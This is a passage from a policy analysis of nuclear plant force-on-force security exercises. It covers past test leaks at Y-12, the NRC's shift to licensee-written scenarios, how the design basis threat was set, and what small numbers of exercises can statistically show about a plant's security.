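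Live tests at Y-12 cost $50,000 to $85,000 each, so the site simulated attacks on a computer and staged only some of them for real. In June 2003 it staged four, and the guards won them all, although the simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The site manager became suspicious, opened an inquiry, and then asked the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General for help. The office reported its findings in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004).

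The day before the test, two guards who were to take part watched the simulations of all four scenarios. Both denied that this affected what they did or what they told others to do. When the investigators watched the simulations, they realized that certain events would reveal which of the four attacks was under way. An expert on the software at Sandia National Laboratories agreed that watching them in advance would give away too much.

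The DOE Office of Inspector General concluded that the results were tainted and that nobody should rely on them, but this does not show that the guards won because of the leak. The simulations may have been too pessimistic, and live tests exist partly to catch such errors. Because nobody could tell whether the leak had turned two defeats into wins or changed nothing, the test was worthless.

The manager became suspicious only because the guards did better than predicted. At power plants, guards win more than nine exercises in ten, so a win that followed a leak would not stand out. The lack of a similar scandal there is therefore only weak evidence that leaks are rare.

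### What the guards said about earlier tests

The investigators also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors at Oak Ridge. Several said that managers had been passing on secret details of tests since the mid-1980s, including which building and wall the attackers would go for, what their target was, and whether they would create a diversion. According to one account, in late 2000 or early 2001 managers told guards about an exercise roughly three weeks ahead, including the building, the target, the exact number of attackers and the location of the diversion. The guards then made a special plan to counter the attackers.

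Other witnesses described tricks that needed less information. Managers replaced weaker guards with better-prepared ones, or kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby. Some participants took the batteries out of their laser gear, or covered the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline, so hits would not register.

The investigators called the testimony "credible and compelling", although no witness had documents to support it and the investigators found none. Witnesses named two employees of Wackenhut, the company that had guarded the site since 2000, but both denied leaking anything. They said that Wackenhut concentrated its training on the site's most vulnerable areas, which the tests also focused on. A guard who trained at one building and then saw the mock attackers target it might wrongly assume that somebody had leaked the plan.

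This could well explain some of the stories, but not how guards would know the exact number of attackers or where a diversion would happen. Other parts of the testimony had some support from the company's side. A Wackenhut official had admitted to the department that standby guards had taken part in past tests, and one of the two accused employees knew of tampering with the laser gear years earlier. The company said it had since changed its procedures to stop using standby guards.

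Wackenhut's explanation is also relevant to power plants. A licensee is right to train hardest where its plant is weakest, and its guards will then do better in exercises that target the same places. An outsider who sees only the results cannot tell whether they came from this training or from a leak.

NRC inspectors can call an exercise indeterminate if guards win with a special plan like the one the Oak Ridge guards described. But if a leak only prompted guards to look in the right direction a minute early, inspectors would not see any rule being broken.

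### The test in the patrol car

Test material leaked again at Y-12 nine years later. After an intrusion at the site in July 2012, DOE sent inspectors to evaluate its guards, partly with a written knowledge test. The night before the test, an inspector found a copy in the patrol vehicle of the guard officer escorting him. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), the copy included the answers and had already reached many of the people due to take the test. The inspectors had to rewrite the test.

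The leak began when the inspectors made a reasonable request for someone who knew the site to check the questions. The federal security official at Y-12 did not think it was his job to comment, so the company that operated the site sent the test to the guard company for review. An officer there presented it to colleagues as a revised set of "job knowledge questions" and emailed it to the shift captains, warning that it would not be a good idea for a guard to have the questions "in hand during an audit".

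Everyone at the guard company denied any intent to cheat, but the DOE Office of Inspector General found this hard to believe. The office also thought similar leaks might have happened elsewhere, because an official of the operating company said he had handled inspection materials the same way at another site.

Sharing a quiz is much easier than acting on a leaked plan of attack, so this case is weak evidence of how guards would fight. It is more useful as a warning about relying on insiders to help write a test. The people who know a site best usually work for the organization being tested, and anyone who needs their help has to trust them to keep the test secret.

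### When the licensee writes the attack

The NRC now faces this problem at power plants. Its staff considered their control of the exercise scenarios one of the main protections against conflicts of interest, but since July 2026 licensees have been able to write the scenarios themselves, within NRC limits and with NRC approval.

The change probably increases the risk of foreknowledge only modestly, because some of the licensee's staff already saw the plan about two weeks before the exercise. Staff will now have it from the beginning, and more of them may be involved.

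The greater risk is that the licensee could choose an easy attack. Even after the NRC has set the target and direction, the outcome may depend on details such as timing and how the attackers get through a barrier. The licensee's staff know which details would cause their guards the most trouble. An honest staff member could use that knowledge to write a harder attack than an inspector could after a week on site, but one who wanted the guards to win could use it to choose a plausible attack they were likely to beat, without telling them anything in advance.

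Reviewers can spot an unrealistic plan, but it is harder to notice that the writer left out a better one. They will also have less time. For an inspection with two exercises, the NRC staff allowed 96 hours for four people to develop the scenarios, but only 32 hours for two people to review the licensee's.

Jeremy Groom, the acting director of the NRC's reactor regulation office, defended the change as more realistic, telling Nuclear News that licensees "know their facilities better than we do". The staff had also suggested that licensees might explore conditions that exercises have not traditionally tested. They modeled the option partly on emergency drills, for which licensees already write the scenarios. The analogy is imperfect because an attacker, unlike a fire or a burst pipe, looks for the weakest point in a plant's defenses. A drill that misses the worst case is therefore a bigger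 problem in security than in emergency planning.

The staff also compared their methods with DOE's. At DOE sites, a local team writes a catalog of scenarios, a federal official approves them, and the department's assessors pick one for the test. The staff acknowledged that this approach did not precisely fit privately owned plants. At DOE's Y-12 site, Wackenhut had helped plan the tests that its own guards took, and the inspector general recommended that the department consider whether one contractor should both help plan the tests and supply the guards who take them.

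When the NRC staff proposed the option, they listed its drawbacks. Some licensees might write better scenarios than others, and the NRC and licensees would have new disputes to settle. The public might also think oversight had become less direct, since licensees would be helping to design their own tests. The staff proposed to address that last concern through clear communication, but licensees would still have both a reason and an opportunity to choose an easier attack.

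Other changes could make the exercises more predictable. Licensees already have a formal process for challenging scenarios, described in a document that the industry revised in 2025. At a meeting about that process, NRC and Nuclear Energy Institute staff discussed suggestions to involve licensees more when a scenario is new and to leave out disputed elements until the two sides resolve them. If the NRC adopted both suggestions, unfamiliar attacks would be the easiest to keep out of exercises while a dispute continued.

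The NRC also plans to score scenarios for complexity and set a maximum. *Security Baseline Inspection Program Changes* (Bream, 2026) gives January 2027 as the tentative start. Separately, the staff intend to stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly. This is sensible, since such tactics have led to indeterminate results. But guards can more easily learn all the possible attacks when there are fewer of them.

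### When the licensee runs the exercise

When licensees take over the exercises after the current triennial cycle, the NRC will also lose a way to detect when guards have learned the test. If a guard force regularly beat the attackers in its own exercises but lost to equally strong attackers in the NRC's, the difference would suggest that it had learned its own version of the test. The Nuclear Energy Institute saw a benefit in removing "potential inconsistencies" between the results of NRC-led and licensee-led exercises.

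The institute favors independent attacking teams, which would help because they have less reason to let the guards win. But the NRC commissioners have not decided what will replace the current mock adversary forces.

In the Union of Concerned Scientists statement, Lyman called the planned exercises "stage-managed" and compared them to professional wrestling. The comparison goes too far, because wrestlers know who will win, whereas guards in a licensee-run exercise can lose, and the NRC says it will still choose the target. But Lyman is right about the conflict of interest, since the licensee would have an interest in the result and be responsible for the plan of attack, the guards and the referees. According to Bream, a paper due from the NRC staff in June 2028 will set out the controls needed to keep the exercises within the law. Until then, it is hard to judge how well the NRC could contain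 the conflict.

### Has the format ever changed?

The repeated format could partly explain the low failure rate since 2004. The best check would be results from a year in which the NRC changed the format but not the attackers' strength, but the NRC does not seem to have published any.

The rules for the attackers changed in 2007, when a revision of the design basis threat expanded their ability to work in several teams and enter from several points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. This would have made the exercises less familiar to guards, but it also made the attackers more capable, so if guards had lost more often afterward, either change could have been the cause. The cut from three exercises to two in 2014 gave guards fewer chances to lose but did not make any single attack less familiar. The pandemic drills did change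 the format, but the NRC did not score them.

The 2004 relaunch is more informative, although it changed several things at once. Guards faced laser equipment, a new team of attackers and a tougher design basis threat, and few could have had much practice at the new exercises. By November 2005 the NRC had inspected 20 of the 65 sites, and it told GAO that they had generally performed well. This was the agency's own judgment, without published scores, and the $37 million site was one of the exceptions. Even so, guards should have done badly at first if skill at the test were the main reason for today's results. Their early performance suggests that much of the improvement came before they had time to learn the new test.

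Gradual learning should also have reduced losses gradually, but there has been no such decline since 2012. Guards may have learned most of what they could by then, or new recruits may keep replacing experienced guards. Familiarity with the test may therefore help keep the failure rate low, but it is less convincing as the main reason the rate fell.

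## The case that limits on the mock attackers explain the passes

Guards who win a force-on-force exercise have stopped one defined attacker. The NRC's fact sheet *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) calls this attacker "a realistic attacking force". The NRC's report to Congress on 2025 says more exactly that the mock attackers have the characteristics of the design basis threat. A win is weak evidence about a larger or better-armed group unless the guards won by a wide margin, and the outcome labels do not record the margin.

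This matters more because the NRC bases the design basis threat on both the strongest attack a plant is likely to face and what it can reasonably ask a private company to stop.

### How the NRC set the limit in 2003

The NRC last sharply raised the level of threat that plants must defend against in April 2003, and GAO later reconstructed the process. The NRC's threat assessment staff began with intelligence reports on terrorist attacks around the world and listed the attackers' capabilities. They dropped any capability that a foreign army was more likely to have than a terrorist group. For each remaining capability, they considered who had used it, how often, in how stable a country, and against how well guarded a target. A weapon used in the 2002 attack on a Moscow theater, for instance, might count for less because a theater has much weaker security than a nuclear plant.

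The staff still relied heavily on judgment, because they had very little intelligence about attacks on nuclear plants. They set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger number, but reasoned that a larger cell was more likely to be caught before it could attack. The September 11 hijackers had worked in several teams, but the staff thought that such teams might not all attack the same plant. Intelligence officials told GAO that they had no information contradicting these judgments, but they stressed how uncertain the size of an attack was.

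In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to the industry, other federal agencies and state governments. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons, and to the inclusion of a violent insider. It argued that some of these threats were unlikely and that others cost too much to stop. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million, plus up to $2 million a year. It put the cost of defending against the violent insider at $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff.

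The threat then passed through two rounds of changes, one by the staff and one by the commissioners:

| Feature of the attack | What the staff recommended after hearing the industry | What the commissioners decided |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | An increase | Accepted it |
| Vehicle bomb | An increase, but only to the size the industry had proposed | Accepted it |
| Weapons | A longer list, without several weapons the industry had opposed | Removed two more |
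| Weight each attacker carries | A maximum that would still let attackers move quickly | Lowered it |
| Inside help | An insider who may take an active part | Accepted it, but let plants reduce the likelihood by vetting and monitoring employees |
| Attack from the air | Nothing, because terrorists had rarely used it to get into a fixed site | Left it out as the federal government's responsibility |

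The two weapons the commissioners removed are the strongest example, because the staff had good intelligence for including them. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The memo recording the decision gave no reason for dropping them. In written comments, one commissioner called them the weapons of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that attackers were increasingly likely to use them, but asked whether a private guard force could reasonably be expected to cope. A third wanted to keep both, and told GAO that defending against one of them was affordable.

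The commissioners had no agreed test of what was reasonable, and did not say whether cost should be a factor. GAO thought the commissioners could properly judge what private guards can handle, but recommended that they adopt explicit criteria. The NRC replied that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgment, and that their voting record explained the decisions well enough.

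GAO also found that NRC staff had made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis, not from the industry's objections. They had consulted the industry while still assessing the threat so they could finish sooner after September 11. The agency has since gone back to assessing the threat before consulting the industry.

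It is hard to prove from this sequence that industry pressure caused the changes, since the objections might have persuaded an honest analyst. A comparison with DOE is more informative, because DOE used similar intelligence to define the threat of radiological sabotage at its own sites but included several weapons that the NRC left out. GAO judged the NRC's version generally less rigorous. Terrorists would have had the same aim at both kinds of site, so it is hard to attribute the difference to them.

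The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, wrote in the early 2010s that NRC-regulated sites had to prepare for at most half as many attackers as DOE sites. The NRC keeps its number secret. It rejects comparisons with DOE sites that hold nuclear weapons because a stolen weapon could do far more harm, and thieves would have to fight their way out as well as in. POGO also says that DOE lowered its own number after complaints about cost. If so, DOE's assumptions about attackers, like the NRC's, depend partly on the cost of defending against them.

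### Enemies of the United States

Since 1967, a rule has also exempted nuclear plants from having to protect themselves against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". NRC officials told GAO that the rule was written with a possible Cuban attack on a Florida reactor in mind. According to the Congressional Research Service, the NRC says the rule was mainly meant to free private owners from defending against attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out.

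The rule's purpose is sensible, but its wording is broad. Al Qaeda was plainly an enemy of the United States, and "other person" could cover its members. The NRC used the idea behind the rule to decide which of the attackers' capabilities to include in the threat, though not to excuse plants from defending against such groups. The Nuclear Energy Institute cited the rule when it objected to certain weapons and to the larger vehicle bomb.

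The rule is awkward to apply here because it sorts attackers by who they are, while the design basis threat describes what they can do. For example, a terrorist can carry a weapon designed for an army. In 2003 the commissioners asked the agency's lawyers to explain how to tell when a capability was characteristic of an enemy of the United States. The lawyers wrote an analysis but did not submit it for the commissioners' approval, and GAO found no agreed definition.

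### Why plants need a limit at all

A security standard with no limit on the attackers would be impossible to meet, since one can always imagine a stronger attacker. Engineers design a bridge for a certain load for the same reason. With a limit, a licensee knows what to build and inspectors know what to test. Results from different plants also become at least roughly comparable.

A limit also has legal reasons. The commissioners said in 2003 that plants do not have to "defeat" an attack, because that might require offensive tactics that private guards cannot legally use. The guards only have to stop attackers from destroying the equipment that keeps the fuel safe. When it announced the revision, the NRC described the new threat as the "largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to face under existing law.

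The government is supposed to deal with larger attacks. The NRC works with the Federal Aviation Administration on the threat of air attack, and with the Department of Homeland Security and the police on attacks that might overwhelm a plant's guards. Since 2002, it has also required plants to prepare for large fires and explosions, including those a plane crash might cause. New reactor designs must withstand the impact of a large airliner.

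This is a good reason to have a limit, but it does not show that the NRC has set it at the right level. The argument also makes public safety depend on outside help that the exercises do not test. GAO noted that plants only simulate calling the police and other agencies, so a win is little evidence of how quickly help would arrive or what it could do. If the attackers exceed the design basis threat, the guards might need to hold out until that help arrives.

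### What happens when the limit stands still

The NRC raised the limit on the mock attackers in 2003, so the limit alone cannot explain why failures fell after the 1990s. It better explains why failures have stayed rare. Once the limit stops rising, every new fence or camera increases the defenders' advantage, and a licensee can keep adding them until its guards nearly always win. When the commissioners approved the 2003 threat, they told the staff to expect a period of "regulatory stability" without major changes. The NRC did expand the attackers' capabilities in 2007. But a staff proposal to add more failed on a 2–2 vote in January 2009, according to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The NRC's *Force-on-Force Security Inspections* says the agency periodically reassesses the threat, and the agency may have changed the secret details since then. It does not seem to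 have announced another increase as large as the one in 2003.

A low failure rate against a fixed attacker doesn't show how plants would do against a slightly stronger one. Imagine two plants that each lose 5% of their exercises. Suppose we score strength in points, and each guard force's performance varies along a bell curve. Plant A's guards are only a little stronger than the attackers but perform consistently, with an average lead of 3.3 points and a standard deviation of 2. Plant B's guards are much stronger on average but erratic, with an average lead of 9.9 points and a standard deviation of 6. The table shows how often each plant would lose as the attackers got stronger.

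| Strength of the attackers | Exercises lost at Plant A | Exercises lost at Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the design basis threat | 5% | 5% |
| 2 points stronger | 26% | 9% |
| 4 points stronger | 64% | 16% |

The numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. Decades of exercises at the design basis threat could not reveal the difference between these plants, even though one plant's chance of stopping an attack would fall sharply if the attackers were slightly stronger.

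Some plants have a margin. GAO found extra guards at most of the sites it visited, and it also found vehicle barriers that stood farther out than the 2003 threat required. Other plants may have very little margin. The Nuclear Energy Institute said in 2003 that some sites did not have enough land to keep the larger bomb in the NRC's draft at a safe distance. The guards at the $37 million site had no margin on the number of attackers, because they relied on counting them.

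Around 2005 the NRC's commissioners approved an option to run exercises with attackers stronger than the design basis threat. An inspection then usually had three exercises, and a licensee whose guards had clearly won the first two could volunteer for a harder one. Such an exercise would have been close to an ideal test of whether limits on the attackers explain the passes, because the guards, the plant and the format would have stayed the same while the attackers gained capabilities.

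It is unclear whether any licensee ever volunteered, and the NRC does not appear to have published a result. Licensees had little reason to, since a loss would have embarrassed them and might have led to calls for expensive upgrades. The opportunity probably disappeared in 2014, when the NRC cut inspections to two exercises. Even if some plants had taken part, their results would have overstated the industry's performance, because only plants that had just won twice could volunteer. Still, a few dozen such exercises would have shown more about the margin than several hundred ordinary wins.

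### The people who play the attackers

The mock attackers could also be weaker than the design basis threat allows. They may have the permitted number of people and the permitted weapons but lack the skill or will to use them fully.

The industry's role has raised this concern since the current program began. For exercises after October 2004, the NRC required the industry to form a trained team of security officers drawn from many plants. The industry chose Wackenhut, the company at the center of the cheating allegations at Y-12, to manage the team. Wackenhut guarded about half of the country's nuclear power plant sites, so it was managing mock attacks on many of its own guards. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO said in 2004 that the choice raised questions about the team's independence.

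Wackenhut no longer manages the teams, and officers may not attack their home plants. The NRC said in its report on 2012 that the teams continued to be credible and well trained. No public evidence shows that a team has deliberately gone easy on the guards. Many of the attackers presumably take pride in their skills and want to win.

The special-operations advisers who help the NRC supervise the exercise should quickly notice attackers who are unfit or use poor tactics. They would find it harder to notice that a team following the plan competently had missed an opportunity halfway through. The attackers also work from a scenario that the NRC has approved in advance, whereas a real group could choose its own plan and might spend months looking for the best one.

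The NRC and Lyman disagree about who supplied the mock attackers in the 1990s. The NRC says that plant operators assembled the teams, partly from their own guards, while Lyman says that the NRC provided the attackers. If the NRC is right, the attackers have become better and somewhat more independent while failures have fallen, which is evidence against the idea that weak attackers explain the passes. That idea is more plausible if Lyman is right, because the industry would then have gained more control over the attackers during the same period.

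### A cap on each scenario

The NRC staff now plan to limit individual exercises more tightly than the design basis threat does. In February 2026 they told the commissioners that they would adopt a method that scores each attack scenario on the threat features it uses and sets a maximum score.

Suppose a vehicle bomb were worth four points, a second attacking team three and an insider three, with a cap of seven. A scenario could include any two of these, but not all three. The plant would still have to be able to stop an attack that used everything in the design basis threat, but no exercise would show whether it could. Guards might beat every permitted combination and still lose to the full one, because they would have to deal with all three at once.

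With the cap, the staff wanted to avoid overly complex scenarios, make exercises more consistent, and use intelligence to focus on the most probable features of an attack. Simpler scenarios also need fewer simulations, and simulations can distort a result. DOE already uses a similar method, the Graded Adversary Scenario Scoring Matrix, and a working group with members from DOE, the Defense Department and the NRC recommended adapting it.

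These reasons are defensible. The design basis threat lists what attackers might have, but a real group might not bring all of it at once. Earlier exercises did not necessarily use everything on the list either. The ones GAO watched included the full number of attackers, a vehicle bomb and explosives, but only a passive insider, who helps without joining the attack.

But the staff also said that the cap would keep scenarios "reasonable for a private security force to defend against". The commissioners had already applied that test when they decided what to put in the design basis threat, and had removed weapons partly because of it. Applying it again to each exercise would weaken the mock attackers a second time. The 2005 law requires exercises to simulate the threat "to the maximum extent practicable". Under that wording, the NRC clearly doesn't have to stage what it cannot simulate safely,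 but it is less clear that the agency may leave out a combination because guards might find it too hard.

The industry is also writing the scoring method, although the NRC staff must evaluate it before endorsing it. The Nuclear Energy Institute planned to submit a version in February 2026, but the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists a closed meeting with the institute on April 22 to discuss a submission that was still planned. The staff told the commissioners about the cap but did not ask them to approve it, and the commissioners' April decision does not mention it.

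The NRC staff's plan to stop live testing of certain tactics raises a similar problem. The staff's example is a narrow, unguarded opening that crosses a security boundary. Mock attackers and guards cannot realistically act out a fight over such an opening, and the staff said that attempts had produced unfair encounters and indeterminate results. Inspectors would instead look for such weaknesses during other inspections. That is better than relying on a bad simulation, but a paper review or a site tour cannot show whether guards would respond in time.

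The staff acknowledged that the cap could "create a perception that exercises do not test the full DBT" (design basis threat), and that dropping some tactics could create a similar impression. That perception would be correct, because the exercises would not test any combination the cap excludes or any tactic the NRC no longer stages. The staff may be right that the tradeoff is worthwhile, but a win under the new rules will be evidence about a narrower range of attacks. With licensees also writing many of the scenarios, the failure rate could fall further without any improvement in security.

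The NRC may also change what the mock attackers have to achieve. In June 2026 it proposed *Modernizing Security Requirements*, a broad revision of its security rules meant to reduce the burden on licensees while keeping security adequate. Lyman says that under the proposal, even a deliberate meltdown as severe as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island would not count as radiological sabotage if the expected radiation doses to the public stayed within set limits. If that became the standard for exercises, attackers would have to do more damage to win.

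### How real attacks compare

Few people have attacked nuclear sites, so there is little experience to check the limit against. The known cases suggest that the attackers' strength is only part of the problem.

In November 2007 two small armed groups attacked Pelindaba, a South African nuclear research site that stored highly enriched uranium. One group got through the fence, reached an emergency control room, shot a man there and escaped. The other exchanged fire with guards and fled. Nothing known about either group suggests that it exceeded the US design basis threat, which includes several teams entering at different points. Like the 2012 break-in at Y-12, the attack is better evidence of poor day-to-day security than of a limit set too low.

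In August 2014 a saboteur at Doel, a Belgian nuclear power plant, drained the lubricating oil from a turbine, which badly damaged it and kept the reactor shut for months. Investigators have never publicly identified the culprit, who was probably an insider. The threat that US plants must defend against includes insiders, but a force-on-force exercise is a poor test of one who works quietly and alone, because the guards have nobody to fight. Plants rely mainly on vetting and monitoring employees to stop such a person. The turbine was also outside the nuclear part of the plant, so a US exercise would probably not have counted its loss as a defeat.

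Drone strikes are the clearest example of attacks beyond the limit. Drones hit the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine in April 2024, and in February 2025 one tore a hole in the shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chernobyl. Neither attack caused a dangerous release of radiation. Both happened during a war, and the U.S. rule about enemies would leave such an attack to the military. Lyman says the NRC has never required plants to defend against attacks by jets or drones.

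Drones probably no longer belong only to foreign armies. In 2003 the NRC staff favored including equipment that attackers could easily buy, and left out infiltration by air because terrorists had rarely used it against fixed sites. Drones are now cheap and widely available, and armed groups as well as armies have used them, so the same tests would give the staff a much stronger reason to include them in the threat today. The NRC takes part in a joint working group on uncrewed systems with DOE and the Defense Department, but the NRC's exercises cannot show how well a plant would cope with an armed drone until the agency adds one to the attackers' equipment.

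## How much one or two exercises can show about a plant

In the three-year cycle that began in 2026, the NRC runs one exercise at each plant. Suppose the mock attackers are as strong as any real group, nobody has leaked their plan, and the guards win. The win is encouraging, but one exercise is a very small sample, because guards who would lose half of all such attacks would still win a single exercise half the time.

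### What an unbroken run of wins rules out

Inspectors cannot observe a plant's chance of losing an exercise directly, so they have to estimate it from wins and losses. The arithmetic is simplest if the guards have the same chance of losing each exercise and one result does not affect the next. Real exercises fit these assumptions badly, but the assumptions are a useful place to start.

If the chance of losing an exercise is p, the chance of winning n exercises in a row is (1 − p)^n. A weak plant could win them all by luck, but this becomes less likely as n grows. By convention, statisticians reject luck as an explanation when the chance of such a record is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the 95% upper bound on the chance of losing. A plant with a higher chance of losing would have had less than a 5% chance of winning all n exercises.

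The table gives this bound for different numbers of exercises. The last column gives the chance that the same number of exercises would expose a weak plant, one that would lose one attack in five.

| Exercises | Upper bound on the chance of losing, if the guards win them all | Chance that the weak plant loses at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% |
| 2 | 78% | 36% |
| 3 | 63% | 49% |
| 14 | 19% | 96% |
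| 59 | 5% | Over 99.9% |

One win rules out only a plant that is almost certain to lose. Ruling out a plant that loses one attack in five takes 14 wins in a row, or 21 years of exercises at two per inspection. Ruling out a plant that loses one attack in 20 takes 59 wins in a row, which would require almost 90 years at two exercises per inspection and 177 years at one.

The bound, a 95% loss rate for a plant with one win, is a worst case. The actual rate is probably lower, because guards at other plants rarely lose and inspectors have also looked at this plant's fences, cameras and training. But all of that evidence comes from outside the exercise, and the win adds little to it.

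Engineers who test security equipment do the same arithmetic. According to *Gathering Performance Data* (2010), a training module from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear security, a sensor must pass 19 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 85% of intruders. Showing at least 90% detection takes 29 tests, and 95% takes 59. If the testers allow one failure, the numbers rise to 30, 45 and 93. The success rate in a small sample can be misleading. In the module's example, a sensor that raises the alarm in four tests out of five has a success rate of 80%, but the result supports a claim of only 34% at 95% confidence.

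Other published work on sample size also deals mainly with equipment. Sandia National Laboratories' *Tables for Trials and Failures with PD for Designated Confidence Level* (2014) covers sensors and other security components, and Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues explain how to calculate the minimum number of pass-fail tests for a detector. Someone can walk past a sensor 59 times in a day or two, but nobody can stage 59 mock attacks on a plant. Sandia recommends repeated trials for individual parts of the system and classes force-on-force exercises separately, as whole-system tests that help to find weak areas.

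The NRC does not seem to have published a statistical case for any particular number of exercises. That would not be unusual. Ganesh writes in *Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process* that teams testing computer security usually stop when they run out of money or time.

### Wins and losses carry different weight

A few exercises are more useful for finding faults than for certifying a plant. If a plant would lose one attack in five, three exercises would have about a 50% chance of revealing the weakness. The NRC's cut to two exercises in 2014 reduced that chance to 36%, and the cut to one in 2026 reduced it to 20%.

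Inspectors learn much more from a loss than from a win. In a hypothetical group of plants, half would lose 2% of exercises and the other half, the weak ones, would lose 20%. Before any exercise, a given plant has a 50% chance of being weak. That chance falls to 45% if its guards win the first exercise and to 40% if they also win the second, but it rises to 91% if they lose the first. A loss changes the estimate more because it is ten times as likely at a weak plant, whereas both kinds of plant usually win.

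These figures slightly overstate how much the old format can show, because two exercises in the same week are not fully independent. They involve the same site, mostly the same guards and often the same radios. If a single fault decides both results, the second exercise adds less information than the table implies.

### What the whole fleet's record can show

Combining results from all plants gives a larger sample. In 2025, plants lost two of 33 exercises, a rate of 6%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 20%. The interval is the range of loss rates that fit the result reasonably well, so from that year alone, the fleet's true rate could plausibly be as low as one in 140 or as high as one in five. Across the seven years with full figures and mostly normal exercises, plants lost eight of 259, which narrows the interval to about 1.3% to 6%.

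It is harder to tell whether the rate is changing. In its report on 2025, the NRC says the number of ineffective exercises "has remained stable". Lyman (2014) made a similar observation as a criticism in *The NRC's Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants are Again under Attack*, writing that plants were failing about 5% of the time, with no significant downward trend.

The number of exercises guards lost each year from 2018 to 2025 fits a constant rate. If guards lost an average of one exercise a year at random, about three of the eight years should have had no loss, three should have had one, and two should have had more. Two years had no loss, four had one, and two had two, which is a little steadier than chance would predict.

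But eight losses would also fit many other patterns. If the loss rate had doubled from 3% to 6% halfway through the period, the counts would probably not have shown it, and a halving could easily have gone unnoticed too. The flat trend is therefore weak evidence both for the NRC's reassurance and for Lyman's complaint that plants had stopped improving.

A year without losses is also weak evidence of improvement. If the guards' true loss rate is 5%, the chance of a year without a loss is 18% with 33 exercises and 40% with 18, which is about the number the NRC will run each year at one per plant. Running fewer exercises also makes a decline harder to notice. If the true loss rate rose to 10%, the chance of a year without a loss would be only 3% with 33 exercises, but 15% with 18.

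Even a precise figure for the fleet would be an average, which can hide large differences between plants. The NRC inspected 53 power plants in the last full cycle. Guards at all 53 might have a 3% chance of losing a given exercise, or guards at 45 might never lose while those at the other eight lose one exercise in five. With two exercises per plant, both fleets would produce about three losses per cycle.

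The two fleets would differ in how often a plant that lost in one cycle lost again in the next. If every plant had the same 3% chance of losing an exercise, the chance of a repeat loss would be 6%. In the uneven fleet it would be 36% until the licensee fixed whatever was wrong. The NRC could check its own records for repeat losses, but outsiders cannot because the public reports do not name the plants that lost.

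### The average route and the weakest one

The calculations so far treat each exercise as a random draw from the attacks a plant might face. That suits some security tests. According to the National Academies' *Review of Department of Defense Test Protocols for Combat Helmets* (2014), it is reasonable to assume a constant chance of failure when testers fire at one size of helmet, in one spot, under one set of conditions. Mock attacks, however, differ in target, route, timing and personnel. The plant also changes as guards leave and licensees build new fences, so a win from 15 years ago may reflect a defense that no longer exists.

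More importantly, neither inspectors nor attackers choose scenarios at random. The NRC designs its scenarios to probe potential weaknesses, so guards who win have usually beaten a harder attack than a random one, and their win is more informative than the simple arithmetic implies. If inspectors have found the plant's weakest point, the guards should do at least as well everywhere else, so any lower limit on their chances there applies to the whole plant.

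A real attacker would look for the weakest point. Suppose a plant has ten possible routes of attack. On nine of them attackers have a 2% chance of success, but on the other they have a 60% chance, perhaps because a building hides them from the cameras. The average is only 7.8%. If the NRC ran two exercises on different routes chosen at random, the guards would win both about 85% of the time, even though an attacker who knew about the weak route would succeed 60% of the time.

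The plant's real security depends heavily on what attackers know. Attackers who chose a route blindly would succeed 7.8% of the time. Those who had a 50% chance of identifying the weak route, and otherwise took one of the others, would succeed 31% of the time. The Nuclear Energy Institute wants the NRC to stop assuming "an omniscient insider" when it defines the threat. This is reasonable because few attackers would have a helper who knew everything, but if the mock attackers know less, the exercises will test something closer to the average route. Lyman argued the opposite in 2014, that the mock attackers should be free to use any scenario within the design basis threat, including ones that use its capabilities in new ways.

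The inspectors' choice of route matters just as much. If they spot the weak route during planning week and attack there, a single exercise has a 60% chance of exposing it. Inspectors choosing at random would need nine exercises, each on a different route, to do as well. If the licensee then fixed the fault, an informed attacker's chance of success would fall from 60% to 2%, though the average across routes would fall only from 7.8% to 2%.

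The choice of route can also make an exercise easier for the guards. If a licensee wrote its attack along one of the nine strong routes, the guards would win 98% of the time, compared with 40% on the weak route at the same plant. The example exaggerates licensees' freedom, because the NRC still chooses the directions of attack.

The fleet's 3% loss rate in exercises is hard to translate into the risk that a real attack would succeed. It is probably higher than the success rate of attackers who followed random plans, because inspectors look for weaknesses, and probably lower than that of equally strong attackers who had months to find the best plan. How far it is from either depends on how good inspectors are at finding weak points in a week. The exercise results cannot show that, because defenders would also keep winning if inspectors never found the weak route.

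### What simulated attacks add

Computer simulations can cover many more attack routes than live exercises. The best known in this field is probably the Joint Conflict and Tactical Simulation, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed and several government and military agencies use. It contains data on terrain, sensors and the effects of weapons. As Sandia National Laboratories uses it, one person moves the guards, another moves the attackers, and each side can fire on the other. Analysts repeat each attack several times so that one lucky shot does not determine the result. They can also add a camera or a guard post and run the same attack again, which would take months at a real plant.

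Running a simulation many times reduces the effect of luck on the results. If simulated guards won 300 attacks in a row, the upper bound on their chance of losing would be about 1%. That bound applies only to the simulation, because extra runs cannot correct a wrong assumption about how quickly attackers get through a door or whether a guard will notice a faint alarm. The two operators may also learn each other's habits, in which case the runs are not independent.

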